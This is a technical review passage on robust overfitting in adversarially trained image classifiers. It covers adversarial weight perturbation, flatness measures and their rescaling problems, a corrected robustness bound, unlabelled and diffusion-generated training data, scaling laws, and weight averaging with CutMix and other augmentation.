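The loss landscape becomes sharper as robust overfitting sets in. In *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, Xu and Zhang found that the top Hessian eigenvalues rose about fourfold after the first cut in the learning rate. According to an old hypothesis in machine learning, weights in flat regions do better on new data than weights in sharp ones. If this is true of the robust loss, keeping the weights in flat regions should reduce robust overfitting.

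The usual argument for the hypothesis is that training and test images give slightly different loss landscapes, so their minima are in slightly different places. If both landscapes are parabolas with curvature h and their minima are 0.1 apart, the test loss at the training minimum is ½h(0.1)² above its lowest value. That difference is 0.05 for h = 10 and 0.8 for h = 160. The argument depends on the shift being equally large in both cases, which isn't guaranteed.

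### Sharpness and the robust generalisation gap

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, looked for this connection in a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10. They moved the weights of successive checkpoints along random directions, computed new adversarial perturbations at every point, and plotted the robust loss. Two earlier groups had reused perturbations computed at the original weights and found no clear connection. Such perturbations become less effective once the weights move, so those groups' plots understated the robust loss.

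Up to the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, the landscape stayed flat and the network was about equally robust on training and test images. After that, the landscape became sharper and the gap between training and test robustness widened. By epoch 200, robust accuracy was 84% on the training images and 43% on the test images. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern with other architectures and datasets, with Euclidean perturbations, and with smooth learning-rate schedules.

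Networks trained with TRADES, with additional unlabelled images or with early stopping also had flatter landscapes and smaller gaps than a network trained to the end with PGD. Early stopping gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust accuracy on test images, because the network had reached only 60% on the training images. A network can therefore have a flat landscape and a small gap because it fits its training images badly. Sharpness and the gap both grow as the fit gets closer, so their correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other.

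### Adversarial weight perturbation

To change the sharpness directly, Wu and colleagues attack the weights as well as the images. Let θ_l be the weights of layer l and v_l a shift of those weights. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) aims at

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|\theta_l\|}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta+v,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i).$$

Each image has its own perturbation δ, but all the images share the shift v. With the default settings, an iteration has four steps.

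1. Ten-step PGD attacks the images of the batch at the current weights.
2. With the perturbed images fixed, the method moves the weights in the direction that raises the average loss of the batch. The shift in each layer can be at most γ times the length of that layer's weights. For γ = 0.005 and a layer of length 20, the limit is 0.1.
3. The optimiser computes the gradient of the loss at the shifted weights, on the same perturbed images.
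4. The method removes the shift and applies this gradient to the original weights, so that θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ + v).

In the parabola example, a shift of 0.1 from the lowest point raises the loss by 0.8 when the curvature is 160 and by only 0.05 when it is 10. Minimising the loss at shifted weights therefore favours the flatter minimum. Finding the shift in one step gave almost the same robustness as taking five or ten, and it adds about 8% to the training time.

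The next table is from *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a companion to their work on MLCAT. It shows the robust accuracy (%) of a ResNet-18 under PGD, first for the best checkpoint and then for the final one.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | SVHN, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.3 / 45.1 | 53.2 / 45.1 | 27.8 / 21.0 | 69.4 / 66.0 |
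| With AWP | 55.5 / 54.6 | 59.5 / 55.2 | 30.9 / 30.5 | 72.7 / 72.5 |

On CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm, AWP reduced the drop in robust accuracy after its peak from 7.2 points to 0.9 and raised the peak by 3.2 points. On SVHN, the network still lost 4.3 points after its peak. Wu and colleagues also used AutoAttack to test WideResNets on CIFAR-10, where AWP raised the best robust accuracy from 52.6% to 54.0% for standard adversarial training and from 53.1% to 56.2% for TRADES. In their experiments, AWP beat early stopping, while weight penalties, cutout and mixup did not.

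Wu and colleagues also justify AWP with a PAC-Bayesian bound on the robust generalisation gap. The bound depends on how much random shifts of the weights raise the loss on average. AWP controls the largest rise, and the average cannot exceed it. The bound makes flatness a plausible goal, but it does not show that flatness produced the measured gains.

### When flattening goes too far

A flatter landscape did not always make the network more robust. With γ at 0.02, Wu and colleagues obtained their flattest landscape and smallest gap, but robust accuracy fell on both training and test images. They also tried random shifts of the weights, which had to be about as long as the weights themselves to flatten the landscape as much as AWP did with γ at 0.005. With shifts that large, the network fitted the training images so poorly that its test robustness fell too.

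Yu and colleagues conclude that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting, and that resistance to shifts in the weights is not useful in itself. They argue that a network trained to withstand large weight shifts has less capacity left to resist attacks on its input. The 3.2-point rise at the best checkpoint is consistent with their conclusion, because overfitting can begin before the peak and lower it.

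They also varied which images determine the shift. The late decline disappeared when they used only images with a small robust loss, but it remained, and robustness was worse, when they used only images with a large loss. Their method, robust weight perturbation, therefore chooses the shift as MLCAT does, using only images whose loss is below a threshold. Few images are below the threshold early in training, so the method hardly perturbs the weights then.

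With this change, the ResNet-18 reached 58.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at its best checkpoint and 58.0% at the end, about three points more than with AWP. The size of the gain depends on the attack. For a WideResNet, robust accuracy rose from 58.6% with AWP to 62.9% under 20-step PGD, but only from 55.8% to 56.6% under an attack on the logit margin. GAIRAT and MLCAT's loss scaling also looked much better under PGD with the cross-entropy loss than under other attacks, so the logit-margin figures are probably closer to the true improvement.

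Xu and Zhang suspect that AWP penalises curvature too much, because in their runs it kept the eigenvalues low but left the training loss high. Their analysis suggests that some curvature may be unavoidable in a robust network, as does Liu and colleagues' proof that attacks sharpen the loss landscape of logistic regression. Xu and Zhang propose penalising curvature selectively and sparing the directions that carry robust features. Nobody has yet shown that such a method would do better than AWP.

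### Why the scale of the weights matters

AWP limits each layer's shift in proportion to the length of that layer's weights because sharpness on its own depends on how a network divides its scale between layers. For example, a network with one ReLU neuron outputs b·max(0, ax) for an input x. Multiplying a by ten and dividing b by ten leaves every output unchanged. If the only training example is x = 1 with a target of 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)², both versions in the table fit it perfectly.

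| Weights (a, b) | Sharpness | Loss after adding 0.01 to b | Loss after raising both weights by 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.005 | 0.0002 |

The second version is fifty times as sharp, although the two networks compute the same function and are equally robust. Shifting the weights by a fixed amount also affects the two networks differently, while shifting them in proportion to their size affects both equally. This kind of rescaling is the basis of a standard objection to the hypothesis that flat minima generalise better, because it can make almost any ReLU network arbitrarily sharp.

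Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) showed the problem on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They doubled or halved the weights of all its convolutional layers. Batch normalisation follows each of these layers and cancels the change, so the predictions stayed practically the same. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, measured on the clean loss, fell from 1,990 to 505 when the weights were doubled and rose to 7,936 when they were halved. Across different training methods, they found no correlation between this eigenvalue and robustness.

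### Average-case and worst-case flatness

Stutz and colleagues therefore measure flatness with relative shifts. Their average-case measure is

$$\mathbb E_\nu\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta+\nu,x+\delta,y)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad \|\nu_l\|\le\xi\|\theta_l\|\ \text{for every layer } l.$$

The average-case measure is the rise in the robust loss, averaged over ten random shifts ν and 1,000 test images, which are attacked again after each shift. With ξ = 0.5, the shift in each layer can be up to half the norm of that layer's weights. The worst-case measure instead uses PGD on the weights and the images together to search for the most damaging shift. Such shifts raise the loss so much that ξ has to be much smaller, at 0.00075. A low value of either measure means a flat landscape. Rescaling the ResNet-18 changed the average-case value only slightly,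 from 1.21 to 1.27 or 1.36, and the worst-case value hardly at all.

The main comparison covers 19 ways of training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the correlations also include variants with other settings. The robust loss on test images correlated at 0.85 with average-case flatness and 0.54 with worst-case flatness. Measuring the average-case flatness of the clean loss instead reduced the correlation to 0.27. Within a single training run, both the average-case and worst-case flatness of the robust loss worsened as the test loss rose.

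The table shows selected final checkpoints, with robust errors in per cent. Test errors are measured under AutoAttack. Entropy-SGD is an optimiser designed to find flat regions, AutoAugment is a strong form of data augmentation, and SiLU is a smooth alternative to ReLU.

| Training | Robust error, test | Robust error, training | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional unlabelled images | 48.9 | 43.2 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
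| AutoAugment | 54.0 | 47.9 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AWP | 54.3 | 43.1 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| TRADES | 56.7 | 15.8 | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 46.1 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| SiLU | 60.0 | 5.6 | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Label smoothing | 61.2 | 8.0 | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Standard adversarial training | 62.8 | 10.7 | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Flatness does not reliably rank these methods by robust error. Entropy-SGD has the flattest landscape on average, but its robust error is almost ten points higher than that of training with additional images. SiLU has a sharper landscape than standard training but a lower robust error. AWP is the only method here that trains against the worst shift of the weights, yet four others are flatter in the worst case. Repeating the standard training run changed its worst-case measure from about 6.5 to 5.1, so differences in this measure can also come from chance.

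The flattest networks also tend to fit their training images least closely. Standard training ends with a robust training error of 10.7%, compared with more than 40% for AWP, Entropy-SGD and the additional images. These methods may therefore prevent robust overfitting by keeping the network from memorising its training images, and flatness may be a by-product.

Stutz and colleagues sort the methods into three groups by final robust error. The best group averages 54.3% and the worst 61.0%, but early stopping narrows the gap, with averages of 53.6% and 54.4%. Flatness at the end of training therefore mostly distinguishes runs that overfitted from runs that did not. It is a weak indicator of a network's peak robustness.

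Confidence may also account for part of the correlation. The standard network's robust test loss reaches about 4, well above the 2.3 of random guessing, because the network is very confident in many of its mistakes under attack. Label smoothing, which makes predictions less confident, cut the average-case measure by almost half but lowered the robust error by only 1.6 points.

### Flatness without adversarial examples

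If flatness itself made networks robust, it should also help networks trained without adversarial examples. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can test this. It shifts the weights, computes the gradient there and restores them, much as AWP does, but on clean images.

A loss that tolerates small relative changes in the weights should also tolerate some perturbations of the image, because in a linear layer a change in the input can act like a change in the weights. For a pixel with a value of 0.5, adding 8/255 changes the score as much as raising that pixel's weight by 6.3%.

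In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) cite two earlier papers for the claim that sharpness-aware training can improve robustness without adversarial examples. One of these, Wu and colleagues' paper on AWP, trains on adversarial examples, so only the other, by Wei and others (2023), can support the claim. Walter and colleagues' own analysis leads to a more limited view of what flatness can do.

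They treat the last layer of a network as a linear layer that acts on the features φ computed by the earlier layers. An attack changes the features, and one can rewrite that change as a shift of the last layer's weights W. If p_j is the predicted probability of class j, their measure of sharpness for one image is

$$\kappa=\|W\|^2\;\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\;\sum_i\varphi_i^2 .$$

The middle factor measures uncertainty. With two classes, it is 0.5 when both have a probability of 0.5, and 0.02 when one has a probability of 0.99. The true label does not appear in the formula, so sharpness can be as low for a confident mistake as for a confident correct prediction.

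Walter and colleagues trained several standard architectures on clean images and attacked the trained networks with ten-step PGD at 8/255. During the attack, the sharpness rose, peaked near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising before levelling off. The adversarial examples ended in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong. Walter and colleagues call these regions the "Uncanny Valley". An adversarially trained network may be less confident at such points, so its sharpness may not fall as far.

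In another experiment, Walter and colleagues changed the flatness without retraining by multiplying the last layer's weights by values between 0.25 and 50. This changed the model's confidence but not its predicted classes. Larger weights increase ‖W‖², but for a confidently classified image the uncertainty factor shrinks much faster, so the loss became flatter. They then followed the loss along the path of a weak attack. With a multiplier of 0.5, the loss rose from the first step, while with 50 it stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply.

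Flattening the loss in this way kept it stable over a larger region around each image, but could not move the decision boundary, so every image kept the same margin. This separates flatness from robustness more cleanly than training with AWP, which also changes the boundary and the fit to the training images. But it covers only flatness that comes from confidence. Flatness that comes from features that change little under attack could still increase the margin.

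The result also helps to reconcile two findings that seem to disagree. An overfitted network is confidently wrong on many attacked test images, which makes it flat at those points by Walter and colleagues' measure, but it is sharp by Stutz and colleagues' measure. Both can be true because Walter and colleagues measure the curvature in the last layer at a single point, while Stutz and colleagues measure how much the loss rises when the weights in every layer change by a large amount.

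### An error in the robustness guarantee

Walter and colleagues also set out to prove that low sharpness guarantees a minimum of local robustness. Suppose the features change by at most L per unit of change in the input, and have a length of at least r. For K classes and m features, their bound on how much a perturbation of length δ can raise the loss at a minimum is

$$\frac{\delta^2L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa+\frac{\delta^3}{24r^3}\,KmL^6 .$$

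Even when κ is zero, the second term limits the perturbation the bound can cover. They conclude from this that flatness gives local but not global robustness.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found that the guarantee is invalid for a dataset. The bound omits the gradient of the loss, assuming it is zero at a minimum. But training minimises the average loss, and at that minimum the gradients for individual images can be nonzero and cancel out.

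In Opazo's counterexample, three training points all have the input 1, and two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, where the gradients from the three points cancel. Moving the input of a class 1 point to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the bound of 0.000011.

The measure κ has a second problem. Adding the same vector to every class's weights in the last layer shifts all the logits equally. This leaves the predictions unchanged but can make ‖W‖² arbitrarily large. The common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles κ on average compared with centring the weights on their mean. The problem also affects training methods that penalise κ. Opazo took 45 pairs of models with the same predictions and shifted the weights of one model in each pair to make its κ a hundred times larger. After a single training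 step with the penalty, the predictions differed in every pair.

Opazo's corrected bound keeps the slope. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes, a change of length d in the features raises the loss by at most

$$d\,\|g\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\,d^2 .$$

When the features of five CIFAR-10 networks were perturbed by 0.1% of their length, the slope term that Walter and colleagues omitted was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term they kept. The corrected bound held in all 71,680 tests but was often loose. For perturbations of 1%, it was typically 38 times the actual rise in loss. The bound applies to changes in the features, so a guarantee for images also needs a limit on how fast the features can change with the input.

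The corrections leave Walter and colleagues' experiments largely intact. ‖W‖² is constant within one network, so the second problem rescales the whole curve of sharpness along an attack without changing its shape. Neither AWP nor the measures of Stutz and colleagues use κ, so Opazo's criticism doesn't apply to them.

### Rising and falling sharpness

Sharpness can decrease during adversarial training. Feng and Paudice measured it as the largest Hessian eigenvalue in four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, including a ResNet and a vision transformer. It rose at first and then oscillated with a downward trend. In ordinary training with the same step size η, it usually rose to the stability threshold 2/η and stayed near it. Sharpness also behaved as in ordinary training when they perturbed the images at random in each step instead of attacking them, so a constantly changing loss is not enough to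 cause the decline.

They prove that an attack can have this effect in a model with two weights, p and q, which predicts q(p + z) for an input z. The only training example is z = 0 with a target of 0, and the loss is quadratic for small errors. Without an attack, the loss is zero wherever p or q is zero. From the starting points they consider, gradient descent ends at p = 0 with a large q, where the sharpness is just below 2/η.

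An attack that can change z by up to c produces an error of c|q| at that point, so the point is no longer a minimum. Training now has to bring q to zero, and where q is zero the sharpness is (|p| + c)². Feng and Paudice prove that, for small enough step sizes and under a mild condition on the path, p also ends up small and the final sharpness is of order η + c². With η = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the final sharpness is about 0.02 times a constant, compared with a threshold of 200.

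These results seem to contradict the rising eigenvalues that Xu and Zhang measured, but the two groups trained their networks very differently.

| | Feng and Paudice | Xu and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Full-batch gradient descent | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum, batches of 128 |
| Learning rate | Constant | Cut tenfold at epochs 100 and 150 |
| Sharpness | Rises, then trends downwards | Low until the first cut, then rises |

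The learning rate most likely explains the difference. In Xu and Zhang's runs, the eigenvalues grew only after a learning-rate cut had raised the stability threshold, and Feng and Paudice never cut the rate. The choice of loss function may matter too. Feng and Paudice used the mean squared error, whose curvature in the network's output is constant, whereas cross-entropy flattens as predictions become confident. In Stutz and colleagues' runs, which used cross-entropy and a stepwise schedule, the largest eigenvalue also rose during robust overfitting. Cutting only the learning rate in Feng and Paudice's set-up would show whether the schedule alone can reverse the trend.

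Both groups also measured raw eigenvalues, which depend on the scale of the weights. Halving the weights in front of batch normalisation, for example, would raise the eigenvalues fourfold without changing any predictions. Xu and Zhang's networks used weight decay, which shrinks the weights, so this effect may explain part of the rise. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Stutz and colleagues' measures, which rescaling barely affects, also worsened during robust overfitting.

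## More data, augmentation and weight averaging

In Stutz and colleagues' comparison, training with additional images gave a lower robust error than AWP or Entropy-SGD, two methods that flatten the loss landscape directly. More data, data augmentation and weight averaging can each improve robustness in three ways. They can raise the robust test accuracy of the best checkpoint (the peak), shrink the decline from that checkpoint to the final one, or narrow the robust generalisation gap between training and test images. These effects can occur separately. Early stopping, for example, avoids the decline and keeps the gap small but does not change the peak.

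### Why robustness needs more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that training a robust classifier can take far more examples than training an accurate one. In their main example, the label y is +1 or −1, and the input x is y times a fixed mean vector, plus Gaussian noise. The mean vector has d coordinates, each about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of at most a constant times d^(1/4). The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where w is the average of y·x over the training examples.

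One training example is enough for a clean error below 1%. For a budget ε in the maximum norm, the number n of examples needed for robustness satisfies

$$\frac{c_1}{\log d}\ \le\ \frac{n}{\epsilon^2\sqrt d}\ \le\ c_2,$$

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. With few examples, w consists mostly of noise. On a clean input, the noise in different coordinates largely cancels out. The attack can push every coordinate against the sign of its weight, so the noise adds up instead, and the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The table works this out for d = 10,000, σ = 6 and ε = 0.5, with means of exactly 1 in size.

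| Training examples | Average clean score | Score lost to the attack | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 24,300 | 0.3% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 8,600 | almost 0% | 14% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,100 | almost 0% | almost 0% |

The lower limit applies to every learning algorithm. The best estimate of a class mean from n examples has a typical size of √(n/(σ² + n)) per coordinate. If the perturbation budget exceeds this estimate in every coordinate, the attack can subtract the whole estimate, and the algorithm then has no information left to separate the two classes.

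How much extra data robustness requires depends on the data distribution. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to ±1 needs only one example for any perturbation budget below 1. MNIST resembles this model because its pixels are nearly black and white. Adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images, clean accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set than robust accuracy did.

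These theorems concern the robust generalisation gap. They cannot explain a decline late in training, because the classifier is computed as a simple average rather than trained in steps.

### Unlabelled images

Robustness may not require the expense of labelling hundreds of thousands of images. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) point out that an ordinary classifier is accurate on clean images, so it can label new ones. In the Gaussian example, they prove that the number of labelled examples needed for clean accuracy is also enough for robustness, given enough unlabelled ones. Their bound requires 72 times as many unlabelled examples as the matching bound for labelled ones, but this factor stays the same as d grows.

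For CIFAR-10, the extra data were 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. A classifier picked out images that seemed to belong to the ten classes, and any that were close to a test image were excluded. A network trained on clean images then labelled the rest, and a WideResNet was trained with TRADES on these images and the CIFAR-10 training set. Its robust accuracy was 62.5% under the strongest of several PGD attacks, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. RobustBench lists the new network at 59.5% under AutoAttack.

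Using 100,000 additional images gave about half the gain, although Carmon and colleagues warn that they had trouble tuning the runs with different amounts of data. Having true labels for the additional images made little difference. On SVHN, at a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy under PGD was 75.3% with the 73,000 core images, 86.0% with 531,000 additional unlabelled images and 86.4% when those images had their true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also reports that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement obtained with the same number of labelled images.

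When Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) added 500,000 such images to a WideResNet's training set in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, robust overfitting also disappeared. Rice and colleagues had earlier found much the same, though their results fluctuated widely.

### Generated images

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images later withdrew it because it contained offensive images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the extra photographs with images from a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures. The diffusion model was trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and an ordinary classifier labelled its output.

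Training with one million generated images raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet with 36 million weights from 54.4% to 60.7%, and of one with 267 million weights from 57.1% to 63.6%. With 100 million images and five times as many training steps, the larger network reached 66.1%. These figures are accuracies against AutoAttack combined with another attack that targets each wrong class. AutoAttack alone gave almost the same results.

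The generator was trained only on the training images, so the gain must come from how it fills the space between them. Gowal and colleagues compared images in the feature space of another network. For mixup, which blends two training images, 90% of the results had a training image as their nearest neighbour and only 4% had a test image. For the diffusion model, both shares were 29%, so its output resembles unseen photographs as often as training images. Even blurry samples from a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points, so generated images don't have to be realistic to help.

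The source of the images matters, however. Gowal and colleagues trained networks only on generated images. The network trained on the diffusion model's images reached 58.4% on real test images, 5.7 points less than on new images from the same model. The one trained on images from BigGAN, an older generator, reached 43.3%, which was 51.6 points less than on new BigGAN images. Neither test used training images, so the larger difference reflects how poorly BigGAN's images represent real ones, not the usual robust generalisation gap. On ImageNet, five million generated images raised the robust accuracy of a large ResNet only from 44.4% to 45.3% and hardly changed that of a smaller one.

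*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept almost the same procedure but used a newer diffusion model. Its images had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 1.97 instead of 3.17; lower values mean a closer statistical match to real images. For the network with 267 million weights, AutoAttack accuracy was 65.5% with one million images, 67.9% with five million and 70.7% with 50 million. Training also lengthened from 400 to 800 and then 2,000 epochs, so these figures do not separate the effect of more images from that of longer training.

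An epoch here is still 50,000 images, most of them generated, so additional data does not make it longer. But 2,000 epochs is ten times as many as in Rice and colleagues' main runs. Gowal and colleagues report that 400 epochs on 32 Google TPU v3 cores took 22 minutes for a ResNet-18, 2.5 hours for the smaller WideResNet and 6 hours for the larger one.

Long training on generated images does not seem to cause a late decline. Wang and colleagues report that training on their images eliminates robust overfitting. Gowal and colleagues consider early stopping unnecessary with their cosine learning-rate schedule. The schedule is very unlikely to be the only reason, because Rice and colleagues saw overfitting with a cosine schedule on the original images.

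### Scaling laws and the plateau near 90%

How far could more data and larger networks take this? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images. Each network saw almost every image only once, which leaves little opportunity for the memorisation that accompanies robust overfitting. For N weights and D images of perfect quality, they model the robust test loss as

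$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E .$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, while E remains. For generated images, B and E also depend on the FID. Training takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, so the formula gives the best N and D for any amount of compute. With good images, N and D should grow at about the same rate. With 100 times as much compute, the network should be about 9 times as large and trained on about 11 times as many images.

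By this measure, earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they had. A WideResNet with 79 million weights, trained with as much compute as Wang and colleagues used for their best network, reached 71.6% under AutoAttack. Their network had 267 million weights and scored 0.9 points lower. A larger run took more than 10²¹ operations and used 500 million samples, including 300 million distinct generated images. It reached 73.7%, the highest figure published for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 at the time.

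| Study | Additional images | Largest network | AutoAttack accuracy | Late decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 real | 36 million weights | 59.5% | Absent in Rebuffi and colleagues' run with such images |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million generated | 267 million | 66.1% | Early stopping called unnecessary |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 million generated | 267 million | 70.7% | Reported as eliminated |
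| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million generated | More than 316 million | 73.7% | Little repetition of images |

In the fitted formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. To see whether people do better, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network got wrong. Their average accuracy on the full test set is 90.5%, assuming they would classify all the other attacked images correctly. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or produced a clear picture of another class. The network's robust accuracy is 79.5% when these invalid images are excluded.

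The agreement between the two figures near 90% is suggestive, but the evidence for it is weak. The human estimate comes from three people, who misread more than a tenth of these small images even before the attack. Reaching human-level accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations according to the formula, around a billion times the compute of the largest run, and a curve fitted so far below that point cannot show precisely where accuracy levels off. Wherever the plateau is, scaling alone is not a practical way to reach human-level accuracy.

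Later scaling studies measure different things. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) finds that a tenfold increase in model size lowers the success rate of attacks by about 13 percentage points. That figure averages over random perturbations, masks and natural image corruptions, most of which are not worst-case changes within a budget. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adversarially trains language models to classify text, including spam, and measures the compute needed to hold a strong attack to a 10% success rate. In its spam case study, the compute grew roughly as model size raised to a power between 0.55 and 0.66, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. The compute for adversarial training therefore shrank relative to pretraining compute as models grew. When training used a weaker attack, no model reached the target.

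### How weight averaging works

Most of the networks in the table also used weight averaging. Alongside the trained weights θ, the method keeps a second copy θ′ and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\theta'+(1-\tau)\theta .$$

Gradient steps update only θ, and the averaged copy is used for testing. With τ = 0.999, weights from 1,000 steps ago count 37% as much as the latest ones. Averaging requires storing one more copy of the weights and doing a simple update per step.

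Averaging can raise the peak by cancelling jitter in the weights. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 10, successive weights vary independently around the minimum. Averaging with τ = 0.999 would lower the curvature-weighted variance from 0.05 to 0.000025, compared with 0.0026 for a tenfold cut in the learning rate. Averaging also keeps the averaged weights near the centre of a region without the small steps that let the network fit individual images.

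After the learning rate drops, weight averaging has less jitter to remove. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that it then works like an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined. Adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear, and for a linear model, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. An ensemble helps if its members are equally good but make different mistakes. In a run without robust overfitting, they compared three snapshots with nearly the same robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot misclassified an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly.

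If the snapshots become less robust over time, so does this kind of average, because earlier snapshots count for less and less in it. This fits the ReBAT experiments, where averaging alone raised peak robustness but did not reduce the later decline.

### Why CutMix helps an averaged network

In earlier tests, augmentation had reduced the late decline in robust accuracy without raising its peak. Rice and colleagues saw this with cutout and mixup, and Carmon and colleagues gained essentially nothing from cutout or AutoAugment on the labelled data alone. Rebuffi and colleagues reasoned that augmentation might still help indirectly, by keeping the weight snapshots good enough to average.

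They tested this with CutMix, which replaces a patch of one image with a patch from another. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack and another strong attack, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The model is a WideResNet with 36 million weights, and its checkpoint was chosen by early stopping.

| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
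| Padding and random cropping | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

Without averaging, CutMix did not raise peak robust accuracy, which agrees with the earlier negative results. But it kept robust accuracy level after the learning rate dropped, and averaging then added about 5 points, compared with 0.8 for padding and cropping. The best value of τ fits this explanation. A longer memory was always better with CutMix, while the best memory with padding and cropping was about 130 steps, or a little over one epoch, because a longer one included too many degraded snapshots.

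The first row of the table, where averaging added 7.5 points without any augmentation, is harder to explain, because overfitting should be worst there and the snapshots least worth combining. Perhaps averaging mainly removed jitter in that run, because early stopping selected a point where the weights were still moving in large steps. Reduced overfitting is therefore not the only condition under which averaging helps a lot.

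CutMix with averaging raised the robust accuracy of the 267-million-weight network from 57.2% to 60.1% without extra images. A ResNet-18 improved less, from 50.5% to 52.3%, and its clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points. On SVHN the gain was only 0.5 points, perhaps because many of the dataset's images contain several digits and a pasted patch can add a confusing one.

Mixup helped less than CutMix and worked best when the blended images stayed close to the originals. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine detail across the whole image, while a pasted patch leaves the detail in each part intact.

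### Stronger augmentation without averaging

Li and Spratling (2023) showed that well-chosen augmentation can also help without weight averaging. As *AROID* (2023) summarises their reasoning, more diverse augmentation acts like a larger training set, and harder augmentation reduces robust overfitting by making the images more difficult to fit. If the augmentation is too hard for the network, however, robust accuracy falls even though overfitting shrinks, so a method can eliminate the late decline and still lower the peak.

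Their augmentation, IDBH, combines shifted crops, changes of colour and shape, and random erasing. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports that a network trained with IDBH had a robust accuracy of 50.7% at its best checkpoint and 50.0% at the end of training, under the stronger of two attacks. The paper's own method, SimpleAT, reached 51.5% with the same augmentation and showed no late decline. Even without a decline to prevent, averaging the weights raised this to 52.3%.

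The right augmentation difficulty depends on the network, so *AROID* learns which augmentation to apply to each image during training. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) trains on a simply augmented version of each image and several heavily augmented ones, so that a small network still gets inputs close to the original data. It limits the added computation by using only two attack steps on each version.

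### Learned smoothing and reweighted trajectories

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined averaging with self-distillation in *Robust overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*. In self-distillation, a network learns from the soft targets of an already trained network of the same design, which smooths its predictions. To smooth the path of the weights, the method uses stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which starts after the first learning-rate cut and normally gives every later snapshot the same share. Snapshots from near the peak therefore count as much as later ones, whereas their share of the running average above fades as training continues.

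This may explain why SWA prevents more of the decline. In *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023), SWA without distillation cut a ResNet-18's decline from 5.5 points to 0.3 and raised its peak by 0.9. Distillation alone also helped in Dong, Liu and Shang's runs, but the two gains may not add up when a network uses both methods.

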